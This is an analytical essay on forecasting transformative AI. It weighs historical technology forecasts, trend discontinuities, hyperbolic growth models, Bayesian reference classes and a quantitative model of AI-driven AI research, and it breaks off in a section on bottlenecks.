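In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. It described revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with automatic machines. The group believed cybernation would produce almost unlimited output with less and less human labour. Since most people lived on their wages, the group proposed that the government guarantee everyone an income.

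Congress set up a national commission on automation the same year, and it reported in February 1966. It found that output per hour had grown by about 2% a year in the decades up to the end of the Second World War and by 3.2% a year since. At the faster rate, output per hour doubles in 22 years instead of 35. The commission accepted that technological change had sped up, but it concluded that no sharp break with the past had occurred or was likely in the next ten years. It blamed the high unemployment of the time mainly on weak demand. Roughly,

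growth in hours worked = growth in output − growth in output per hour

If output per hour grows by 3% a year and the workforce by 1.5%, output has to grow by about 4.5% to keep unemployment steady. From 1964 to 1966 American output grew by about 6% a year, and unemployment fell from 5.7% in 1963 to 3.8% in 1966.

The commission was right about its own decade. Productivity growth then slowed after 1973, when the memorandum implied it would soar. The memorandum looks better over a longer period, because the share of American men aged 25 to 54 without a job rose from about 6% in the mid-1960s to about 14% in 2019, although economists disagree about how much of the rise was due to automation. The commission also assumed that extra demand would create work for people, which was a safe assumption in 1966 but would fail if machines could also do the new work.

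### Factories and the dynamo

Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, and people soon expected electricity to transform industry. It did, but slowly. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David pointed out that in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They didn't provide half of it until the early 1920s.

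In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried power from it to each machine. Owners who switched to electricity often just replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shaft and belts, which gained them relatively little. They gained much more by giving each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and build lighter, single-storey factories.

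To get these gains, an owner usually had to build a new factory, and owners whose old factories still made money had little reason to tear them down. If factories last 40 years and owners change the layout only when they rebuild, one in forty factories changes each year. It then takes 20 years for half of them to change, even if every owner knows from the start that the new layout is better. In reality, engineers also had to work out how to design such factories, and electricity had to become cheaper.

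The gains came in the 1920s. David estimated that annual productivity growth in American manufacturing was about five percentage points higher than in the 1910s, and that the spread of separate motors statistically accounted for about half of the increase. That half, about 2.5 points a year, adds up over ten years to 28% more output from the same labour and capital. The estimate rests on a correlation across industries, so other improvements that factories made at the same time may explain some of the effect.

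In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied that the same had been true of the dynamo in 1900. From about 1995 to 2004 American productivity grew roughly twice as fast as in the previous two decades, which fits his argument well. But the forty-year delay reflects how long factories lasted and how hard they were to rearrange, so we can't use it to predict how long a technology should take if its users only have to install software, although they may still have to reorganise their staff.

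### The internet

In a February 1995 *Newsweek* article, the astronomer Clifford Stoll, who had been online for about twenty years, mocked the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet. Amazon began selling books five months later. That December Robert Metcalfe, the co-inventor of Ethernet, predicted that the internet would collapse in 1996. It didn't, and in 1997 he blended his column and ate it in front of an audience. Paul Krugman wrote in 1998 that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had.

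Investors made the opposite mistake. The Nasdaq share index, which included many internet companies, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and didn't get back to its old peak until 2015. Webvan, which delivered groceries ordered online, spent hundreds of millions of dollars and went bankrupt in 2001. Twenty years later such deliveries were ordinary. Webvan's founders had been right that the technology would work and that people would eventually want it, but its shareholders still lost their money.

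Some of the excess cable came from an overestimate of how fast internet traffic was growing. During the boom, telecoms companies and government officials repeated the claim that traffic was doubling every hundred days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman found that it was doubling about once a year. Over four years, doubling every hundred days multiplies traffic by about 25,000, while doubling every year multiplies it by 16. Traffic was growing exponentially, but companies that believed the faster rate laid far more cable than anyone needed.

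Odlyzko writes in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* that technology forecasts are usually far too optimistic, with exceptions such as mobile phones. In the early 1980s the consultancy McKinsey reportedly told the telephone company AT&T to expect about 900,000 American mobile subscribers by 2000, but the actual number was more than 100 million.

### Famous dismissals

On 9 October 1903, two days after Samuel Langley's flying machine had fallen into the Potomac, the *New York Times* suggested that mathematicians and engineers might need one million to ten million years to build a machine that flew. The Wright brothers flew theirs 69 days later. Knowing more about the problem didn't guarantee a good forecast. Wilbur Wright himself had told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years.

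Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said in a speech in September 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the method he had in mind, since firing particles at nuclei one at a time uses more energy than it releases. The physicist Leo Szilard was annoyed by a report of the speech and soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits sets off others. A working reactor followed in December 1942. Rutherford treated the limits of one method as the limits of the whole field, as Hubert Dreyfus later did with chess programs.

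In his 1933 speech, Rutherford wrongly dismissed nuclear power as impossible. By the time Strauss spoke in 1954, people knew it was possible, but he misjudged what it would cost.

### When, and what for

Forecasters mostly misjudged how soon a technology would become profitable, how far it would spread and what people would do with it. Apart from the famous dismissals, few of these errors were about whether something could be done, and reactors, factory motors and online shops all worked. Luu's best example is Dixon, who correctly predicted that telephone lines would become cheaper but wrongly concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. People bought mobile phones instead. Even excavation with nuclear explosives, one of the worst-rated forecasts in Albright's study, was technically possible. The United States used one to dig a large crater in Nevada in 1962, but hardly anyone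 wanted canals dug this way because they would be radioactive.

Some technologies work as their inventors promised and still don't catch on. A column in Prospect recalls that Steve Jobs thought the Segway scooter would be "as big a deal as the PC". It balanced well, but many people found it frightening to ride, and it couldn't manage stairs. Google's smart glasses were also impressive, but people hated the thought that a wearer might be filming them. The consulting firm Gartner's "hype cycle" is a curve on which expectations for a technology soar, collapse and then recover as it finds real uses. The column warns that many disappointing technologies never recover, although enthusiasts commonly take the curve to mean that all of them will.

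It can be hard to tell a technology that people don't want from one that has come too early. Kay wrote in 1998 that automated grocery shops were feasible but that nobody wanted them, yet demand for online grocery shopping followed fairly soon.

Given this pattern, a forecast that AI will be able to do a certain kind of work deserves more trust than a forecast that the economy will have reorganised around AI by a particular year. The pattern is a weaker guide to the use of AI inside the companies that make it, where few outsiders can slow its adoption. Forecasters also sometimes get the science wrong, as they did with human hibernation.

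### Which predictions people remember

Muehlhauser complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting consist of anecdotes. People who think it works list predictions that look brilliant in hindsight, and those who doubt it list embarrassing failures. The stories about Rutherford, Strauss and the *New York Times* are such anecdotes, each chosen because the prediction was so badly wrong.

Selective memory can greatly distort the record of predictions. Suppose that inventors propose 1,000 new technologies and 50 succeed, and that experts dismiss 90% of the failures (855) and 20% of the successes (ten). Nearly 99% of their dismissals are then correct. But nobody quotes an expert who said that a forgotten machine wouldn't work, so a book of famous dismissals would contain only the ten mistakes. With optimistic predictions, people remember the exaggerated promises, such as those about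 the Segway, while accurate predictions from the same period soon sound obvious.

Retelling also makes quotations sound worse than they were. Odlyzko mentions the doubts of Ken Olsen, head of the computer company DEC, who is famous for saying in 1977 that nobody had any reason to want a computer at home. Olsen later said he meant a computer that ran the house. Good predictions get less attention than bad ones. Around 1900 the inventor Hudson Maxim described the technologies he expected, and about a hundred years later the magazine Invention & Technology found most of his predictions impressively close to the truth.

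The systematic studies reduce this problem but don't remove it. Albright judged every forecast on a list, including the forgotten ones, but the list came from an unusually famous book. Karnofsky chose writers known for their fiction, but writers whose imagined futures soon looked silly may have been less likely to stay famous. The forecasters in these studies were right somewhat less than half the time, and Kahn and Wiener were right about computers four times out of five. Someone who had read only the famous cases might instead conclude that experts are always wrong about new technology.

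## Whether history contains such breaks, and how much that should count

A forecaster with a poor record can still be right that a break is coming, so it matters whether technology or economic growth has ever broken sharply with its past. Researchers have looked for these breaks in measurements of particular technologies, such as the power of explosives, and in estimates of population and economic output over thousands of years.

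### Jumps in particular technologies

The research group AI Impacts spent several years searching for discontinuities, and its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how it measured them. Researchers calculated how many years of progress a new record represented at the previous rate of improvement, then subtracted the years that had passed. If a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new record of 800 would represent 200/2 = 100 years of progress, which is a discontinuity of 95 years. The group recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of more than a hundred "large". It called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the jump a real surprise.

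AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of possible breaks, some sent in by other people and some found by the group itself, and had enough data to check 38 measures. It found that 12 of the 38 (32%) contained at least one large, robust jump (AI Impacts, 2015, last updated 2021). Ten events caused all of these jumps. The earliest was an Egyptian pyramid of about 2650 BC, and the latest was a superconductor discovered in 1987. The others included the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first intercontinental missile.

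The group deliberately looked where it expected to find jumps, so 32% is at best a loose upper limit for technology in general. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) also gives a rate of about one large, robust jump per thousand years in each trend. That is about a 1% chance per decade, even for trends that people had picked out as likely to contain jumps.

Nuclear weapons are the leading case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to roughly twice its power. The bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The earlier progress amounts to two doublings in a thousand years, or 500 years each, and going from 2 to 4,500 takes

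log₂(4,500/2) ≈ 11.1 doublings

which would have taken about 5,600 years at the old rate. AI Impacts, using more detailed data, puts the jump at about 7,000 years.

Grace lists several features of nuclear weapons that might explain this. They used a form of energy that physicists had only just discovered, and the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. By the time anyone understood that such a bomb was possible, it was already worth building on a huge scale. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass, so half the material doesn't give half the explosion. Spending on AI is also enormous, but companies have increased it over many years, and people have discussed thinking machines since before computers existed. The dispute about self-improvement is over whether AI research has anything like a critical mass.

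This jump is different from the one in Yudkowsky's comparison between an intelligence explosion and a chain reaction. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that his comparison is about a single pile of uranium going from almost inert to extremely reactive as people add material, not about how much more powerful the bombs were than TNT. So the history of explosives shows that a technology can leap past its predecessors, but it doesn't show that AI research would run away.

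Some jumps were predictable. Ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. If the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 had been able to fly far enough, its top speed would have put it only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Planes then got faster every year, but this didn't affect the transatlantic record until one could fly the whole way. Similarly, if firms can't leave an AI system unsupervised until it is extremely reliable, years of steady improvement might have little effect on employment and then a large effect all at once.

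Jumps can also matter very little. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of the trend. Its owners never filled its holds, and it ran at a loss for years. The telegraph cable of the same year took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything over about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after roughly a month. These cases fit a pattern in AI Impacts' data. Large jumps appeared in 11 of the 16 measures it classed as features of a product, such as a ship's size, but in none of the six that came closer to measuring a product's overall performance.

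AI's history looks smooth by this method. The rating of the best chess program never jumped by even ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead of a short trend. But the method is a poor guide to technologies that are already improving very fast. AI could transform the world with a jump far too small to count as even a moderate discontinuity. If time horizons double every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, a factor of about a billion. To meet the ten-year threshold from a starting point of 16 hours, AI would have to jump to tasks that take a person about two million years.

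Changes in the rate of progress are therefore more relevant to AI than jumps. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time for the output of books fell from 104 years to 43, though output didn't clearly jump. Grace found a fairly sharp change of rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that still needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in some measure of AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, even if the jump itself was unimportant.

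The results also depend on the measure and the expected trend. The *Great Eastern* is 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which fits the earlier warships better. Nuclear bombs were thousands of times more powerful by weight than earlier explosives, but not clearly cheaper for the same explosive force. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* complains that people choose the measure and the period to fit the story they want to tell. AI Impacts partly guarded against this by checking several measures for many of its cases, though it admits that the choices involved a lot of judgement.

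### The doomsday equation

The hyperbola that fits the warships reached infinity in the late 1860s, and Grace's impression is that not much happened. The most famous example of such a curve concerns people. In Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, three members of an electrical engineering department in Illinois fitted this equation to the population of the world:

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

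Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. As *t* approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the population approaches infinity. They dated this to Friday, 13 November 2026.

There was a serious idea behind the equation. Biologists usually assume that a growing population runs short of food and space, so that its growth slows. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people can communicate and work together, so a larger population might get better at overcoming such limits. They assumed that

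growth rate = *a* × *N*^(1/*k*)

and the data gave a *k* of 0.99, which makes the growth rate almost exactly proportional to the population. Twice as many people then grow twice as fast, and each doubling takes about half of the time left until doomsday. With 80 years to go, the population doubles in 40 years, then in 20, then in 10, and it fits infinitely many doublings into the 80 years.

The equation fitted 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, with a typical error of about 7%. Its authors calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. They gave their own date a margin of five and a half years. The fit held for a while after they published it, and Brad Willms, a mathematician at Bishop's University in Canada, notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994 the population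 was still ahead of schedule. Then it fell far behind:

| Start of year | Equation (billions) | Actual, roughly (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

By the start of 2025 the equation required the population to be growing at 53% a year. Even a baby every year from every woman and girl would not be enough, since they make up only half of the population. But actual growth fell behind the equation long before it reached any biological limit. It peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%.

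Scott Alexander argues in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) that the equation failed because people had fewer children. For most of history, better technology had produced more food, which allowed more children to survive, and the larger population had produced more inventions. As people became richer and better educated, and got access to contraception, they chose smaller families. Technology kept improving, but it no longer increased the number of inventors at the same rate. Alexander adds that AI might restart the process by converting money into researchers, so that their number would no longer depend on population growth.

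Von Foerster and colleagues were partly joking. They noted that extrapolating backwards puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before astronomers thought the universe began. They wanted to support birth control, and Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster didn't really believe the population would become infinite. Their forecast is still a strong warning to anyone who extrapolates a hyperbola, because an equation that reaches infinity must usually stop being true before that point. Theirs fitted two thousand years of data well, but it failed because the fit depended on a link between wealth and births that nobody had tested in rich societies.

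### One accelerating curve or a few sudden changes

Researchers who study economic output instead of population can avoid arguing about what intelligence is. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* recommends measuring a singularity by the growth rate of the world economy, since smarter people or machines matter because they get more done. By this measure, history contains at least one enormous break, the Industrial Revolution. DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, agrees with Shalizi that the singularity already happened in the long nineteenth century, and doubts that so profound a change will happen so quickly again.

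Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects another such break. In a paper of 2000 and later articles, he divides history into growth modes, long periods in which the economy grew at a fairly steady exponential rate. In round numbers, it doubled every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years in the industrial age. Farming therefore made growth about 280 times as fast, and industry made it another 60 times as fast. If a new mode sped growth up by a factor in this range, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Afflictor's *Are We Nearing A Dramatic Moment In Economic History?* quotes an article saying that the economy would double "between now and Christmas".

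David Roodman, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, instead fitted a single accelerating curve with random shocks to world output since 10,000 BC. Without the shocks, his model is

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

where *y* is output and *s* is a constant. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential and never reaches infinity. If *B* is above 0, it does, and the time left is 1/(*B* × the current growth rate). At 3% growth, that is 33 years if *B* is 1, but 333 years if *B* is 0.1. Von Foerster's equation has a *B* of about 1. Roodman estimated about 0.55, which gives 61 years.

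Roodman's own median date for infinite output was 2047, which is earlier because he worked from the level of output rather than its recent growth. To be on a curve that reaches infinity in 2047, output would have needed to grow 6 to 7% a year in 2020, about twice the rate before the pandemic. So the world economy has fallen behind Roodman's curve, much as population fell behind von Foerster's.

The two approaches give different forecasts from much the same history. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains that if growth comes in modes, we should expect slower growth in the present mode than on a continuously accelerating curve, but we might also enter a much faster mode. Steady growth since the Second World War counts against Roodman's model. Hanson's model predicts steady growth until the next change, so we can't use that growth to judge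 whether the change is near.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argued that the figures for early history are too unreliable to show steady acceleration, and that the data fit a one-off rise around the Industrial Revolution about as well as a single curve. Estimates of world population in 10,000 BC, for example, range from about 1 million to 10 million. If there were 200 million people in the year 1 and 450 million in 1500, the population grew by an average of 0.054% a year between those dates. If it began at 10 million, it had grown by 0.030% a year before that, so the growth rate almost doubled. If it began at 1 million, it had grown by 0.053% a year, and there was practically no acceleration.

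Roodman replied in the comments that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether *B* equals 1, whereas any *B* above 0 still leads to infinity. He is right about the mathematics, but a small *B* puts that point centuries away, and poor early data make it hard to distinguish a small *B* from zero. Karnofsky, who had used the accelerating curve in his own argument about this century, concluded in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that the data fit the curve reasonably but ambiguously, which seems fair. Nobody disputes that growth is far faster now than in 1700, and one confirmed break is enough to refute the claim that such breaks never happen.

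### Tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; final version 2021), the economist William Nordhaus looks for signs that another break has begun. He argues that fast progress in computing isn't enough to cause one, because people can't eat electronic output and producing almost anything still takes labour, energy and materials. The effect of that progress depends on how easily firms can replace those other inputs with computing.

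Economists measure how easily computing can replace labour by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 12.5% more computing per worker, so its share of their spending rises. If the elasticity is 0.8, they use only about 8% more, and the share falls. When the elasticity stays below 1, labour remains the bottleneck, and further improvements in computers eventually make almost no difference to growth. When it stays above 1, computing gradually takes over production. Since computers also help to make more computers, growth then speeds up without limit.

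In his example, Nordhaus assumes an elasticity of 1.25, a constant number of workers and computing capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth stays unremarkable for decades, then goes off his chart after about 70 years. Wage growth also rises, reaching 200% a year by year 80, although workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero.

His model implies six tests, which he applied mostly to American data up to about 2015. He defined the singularity as growth of more than 20% a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* kept three of his tests, dropped the others and added new ones. The table compares his results with the lab's update of 1 July 2026:

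| Test | Nordhaus | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms can easily replace labour with capital | Ambiguous | Dropped as too hard to track |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive, but about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped, because a singularity might lower the ratio |
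| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive, but over a century away | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| Official figures are missing fast productivity growth | Negative | Dropped for now as too hard to measure |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Hanson's blog, in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, counted four of the six predictions as rejected, which slightly overstates the result because Nordhaus called one of the four ambiguous. The estimate of a century is also softer than it sounds. Capital's share of income was about 40% and had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, and Nordhaus's simulation suggested that growth takes off once it passes 80%. At that pace the rise takes

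(80 − 40) / 0.47 ≈ 85 years

But capital accumulates faster and faster in his own model, so a straight line is an odd way to predict when it will take over. The date would also be earlier if computing capital improved faster than the 10% a year he assumed, and he reported that the cost of computing had fallen by 53% a year since 1940.

The Stanford lab found strong evidence in two of its 12 indicators, mild evidence in four and neutral evidence in six, and saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". It compared each indicator with simulations based on data up to 2019, and called a result mild evidence if it was in the top 20% of the simulated results and strong if it was in the top 5%. Six indicators reached the top 20%, more than the 2.4 or so expected by chance if nothing had changed, but several of the six measure nearly the same thing, such as investment in software. The simulations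 also hold earlier trends flat after 2010, so an old trend counts as evidence simply by continuing, which is the case for both strong results. Output and productivity, where a break would matter most, showed nothing unusual.

These tests are good evidence that no break had reached the American economy by mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about the next ten years, because they detect a break only after AI has changed how firms produce things. Nordhaus himself explained why the past might not be a guide. Going from two pilots to one doubles a pilot's productivity, but going from one to none removes the need for labour altogether. Earlier machines mostly reduced the labour needed rather than eliminating it.

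Later economic models reach similar conclusions about full automation. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gets infinite output in finite time without Nordhaus's assumption that computing improves on its own. In its model, AI improves by learning from data that the economy produces, and this is enough even though extra data become less and less useful. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth under a wide range of assumptions. These results show what would happen if machines could do essentially all work, but not whether they will be able to. In July 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, helped to organise a statement that sixteen Nobel laureates signed. According to the lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the statement warns that AI could bring a larger transformation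 than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. Twelve days earlier the lab's tracker had found no decisive sign of such a transformation, which is compatible with the warning because the statement concerns what AI could do in the future.

### The reference-class problem

Turning this history into a probability requires deciding which past cases AI resembles, which philosophers call the reference-class problem. In the nineteenth century the logician John Venn imagined that nine in ten English people who move to Madeira become ill there, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis who move there get better. Both statistics could be true, but neither would settle whether an Englishman with tuberculosis should go.

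AI belongs to many classes at once. The table gives rough chances of a break on the scale of farming or the Industrial Revolution:

| Reference class | Record | Chance of a break |
|---|---|---|
| Hyped technologies | None in a hypothetical list of 100 | About 1% for each technology |
| General-purpose technologies | Two of 24 | About 8% for each technology |
| Changes of growth mode, counted by time | Two in 12,000 years | 0.25% in the next 15 years |
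| Changes of growth mode, counted by growth | One in about 13 doublings of the economy | About 8% in the next doubling, or 15 years |

The first row applies Laplace's rule to a made-up list. The second uses a list of 24 transforming technologies by the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, with the breaks attributed to the domestication of plants and the steam engine. Including the factory system would also be reasonable and would raise the figure to 12%. The last two rows use the same events, but their figures differ by a factor of 30. If breaks arrive at random over time, they are extremely rare. But if they depend on how much people have produced and invented, an economy that doubles every 15 years should reach the next break far sooner than an economy that doubles every 900.

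The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. "Englishmen with tuberculosis" would be better than either of Venn's classes if there were figures for it. But the narrowest interesting class for AI, technologies that can do the work of inventors, has no earlier members. Broader classes have more cases, but those cases resemble AI less. There is no rule for how much resemblance to give up for more data, and people may prefer the class that gives them the answer they want, as Tooze suspects they do with historical analogies. A reasonable starting estimate is probably a range from well under 1% to about 10%.

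### What the evidence does to the starting point

People also have evidence about AI itself, so a low starting probability doesn't settle the question. Bayes's rule, used earlier in the example of a company's warning, combines the two by multiplying the starting odds by how many times likelier the evidence is if a break is coming than if one isn't. Suppose it is 20 times likelier. Someone who starts at 2% has odds of 2 to 98, which become 40 to 98, or a probability of about 29%. Someone who starts at 10% has odds of 10 to 90, which become 200 to 90, or about 69%. Someone who starts at 0.25% only gets to about 5%. All three have accepted the same evidence and reasoned correctly, but only the one who started at 10% now thinks a break is probable.

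This gives a precise meaning to Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence. To reach 50%, a person who starts at 10% needs evidence that is 9 times more likely if a break is coming than if one isn't. Someone who starts at 2% needs evidence that is 49 times more likely, and someone who starts at 0.25% needs about 400 times. Williams also begins from what he calls default scepticism, since the fastest transformation in human history is unlikely to fall within the next few years. But he admits that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive. The calculation supports that admission, because a sceptic who starts at 2% and ends at 29% still has a lot to worry about.

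The factor of 20 is only an example, and the real figure is hard to defend. Rapid progress on benchmarks counts for less than it might seem, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect it too. If a result has an 80% chance of occurring when a break is coming and a 40% chance when one isn't, seeing it doubles the odds of a break, which raises a probability of 10% to about 18%. Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development should count for more, since fewer people who expect AI to be a normal technology would have predicted it.

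It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the faster rise in benchmark scores and the growing share of research that Claude leads all partly reflect better models from one company. If three independent pieces of evidence each tripled the odds of a break, together they would multiply the odds by 27. If all three had the same cause, the odds might rise by a factor of little more than 3.

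### Outside and inside views

Psychologists distinguish an outside view, which judges a case by the record of similar ones, from an inside view, which reasons about the details of the case. Daniel Kahneman illustrated the difference with a textbook he helped write. His team expected, from its own progress, to finish in about two years. One member then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years; the book took eight years.

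In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about which view to take of AI. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might improve itself until it overtook the rest of the world, perhaps within weeks or even hours. Hanson thought this very unlikely. He argued that farming and industry had given their pioneers an advantage, but others had copied or traded with them, and no small group had ended up with everything. He expected the next growth mode to spread through the world economy in the same way.

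So Hanson took the outside view and still expected an economy that doubles every few weeks. The outside view leads to scepticism only if one picks a reference class in which nothing dramatic happens. Its defenders have to justify that choice and show that the causes of the past record still operate. Von Foerster's extrapolation was an outside view of a kind, and it failed because the causes of the past record had stopped operating.

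Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works well when new cases come from the same process as the old ones, as Kahneman's textbook did, but that a mind redesigning itself is a different process from a farm or a factory. He defended a "weak" inside view, which reasons from causes to rough conclusions about what will happen, and he didn't claim to know when. Hanson answered that anyone can invent new concepts that make a favoured conclusion look natural, so we shouldn't trust such concepts until they have proved useful on cases we can check. This objection is serious because Yudkowsky's argument depends on how strongly each improvement in AI leads to the next, and in 2008 nobody had measured that.

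Events since then have favoured Hanson on how AI would develop. Several companies with enormous budgets have stayed fairly close to one another, and their models have improved over years rather than hours. But Hanson had expected simulated human brains to come before other forms of human-level AI, and machine learning has progressed far more than brain simulation. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that many of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a sudden jump are equally good reasons to expect fast but continuous progress. If that is right, Yudkowsky could be wrong about the jump but still right that AI will soon far surpass people.

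The atomic bomb is a good example of a case where an inside view should outweigh the historical record. In 1939 the record of explosives gave no reason to expect such a weapon. Enrico Fermi thought that a chain reaction in uranium was a remote possibility, and when his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, he said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Within weeks, Leo Szilard and Walter Zinn had found that a splitting uranium nucleus releases about two neutrons, enough in principle to split more than one other nucleus. That measurement was far better evidence than a thousand years of data on gunpowder and TNT, because it tested the step on which the argument depended.

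## Whether AI that improves AI would run away

Whether AI that improves AI would run away depends on how much further progress each improvement makes possible. Leo Szilard and Walter Zinn dealt with a similar question in physics when they counted neutrons to show that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. For AI, economists have a simple model that expresses the further progress from each improvement as a single number, and in 2026 AI companies began to publish data on it.

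### A model of the loop

Suppose that AI systems do all of a company's research and that the company has a fixed number of chips. If its software becomes twice as efficient, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research effort grows in step with efficiency. Now suppose that each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the effort since the field began, yields *r* doublings of efficiency. If *A* is efficiency and *E* is cumulative effort, then in suitable units

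*A* = *E*^*r* and d*E*/d*t* = *A*

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the previous one, but twice as many AI researchers are doing it. It therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes four months.

| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Thousandfold gain |
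|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 1.4 months | About 2 years |
| 1 | The same | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | Almost 5 years | About 18 years |

When *r* is 1.2, infinitely many doublings fit into about three years, so the process runs away until it reaches physical limits. When *r* is 1, growth is a steady exponential. When *r* is 0.7, efficiency keeps rising, but more and more slowly. The first few doublings take similar times when *r* is 1.2 and when it is 1. The third, for example, takes 3.2 months when *r* is 1.2 and 4 months when it is 1.

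In reality companies keep buying chips, and this changes the last case. If computing power grows exponentially, a loop with *r* below 1 settles at a steady pace instead of fading. Progress is then 1/(1 − *r*) times as fast as it would be with the same chips and no loop. With an *r* of 0.5, progress becomes twice as fast and stays at that speed for as long as the supply of chips keeps growing. So a company whose progress has doubled in speed could be at the start of an explosion, or could already have most of the speed-up it will ever get.

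### How large *r* is

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, provides the best-known evidence on the returns to research. They measured research productivity by dividing the rate of progress in a field by the number of people working on it. In the United States as a whole, they found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s but economic growth had not increased, and that research productivity had halved about every 13 years. Doubling the density of chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

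Sceptics such as Thorstad often cite these figures against an intelligence explosion, but falling research productivity is compatible with either a runaway or a slowdown. Between 1971 and 2014 the density of chips doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, which implies an *r* of about 5, far above 1. Chips didn't run away because the number of chip researchers depended on budgets, and making chips denser didn't automatically increase it. If AI can do the research, improving AI has the effect of adding researchers. For the American economy as a whole, the same calculation gives an *r* of only about a third, at which each doubling would take about four times as long as the one before.

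Software should be the closest comparison. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated an *r* of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. They found values above 1 for some other kinds of software, with wide margins of error. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimated *r* for the moment when AI takes over AI research. Their median was 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4 each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last, and at 3.6 it takes about 60% as long.

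These estimates all cover years in which companies were also buying far more computing power for experiments. If the experiments produced much of the progress, more AI researchers working on the same chips would achieve less than the estimates imply. In July 2026 Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a newer paper for METR. It models how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration. The answer depends largely on how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

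### Bottlenecks

If AI makes a share *f* of the work *a* times as fast and the rest stays as it was, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*a*)

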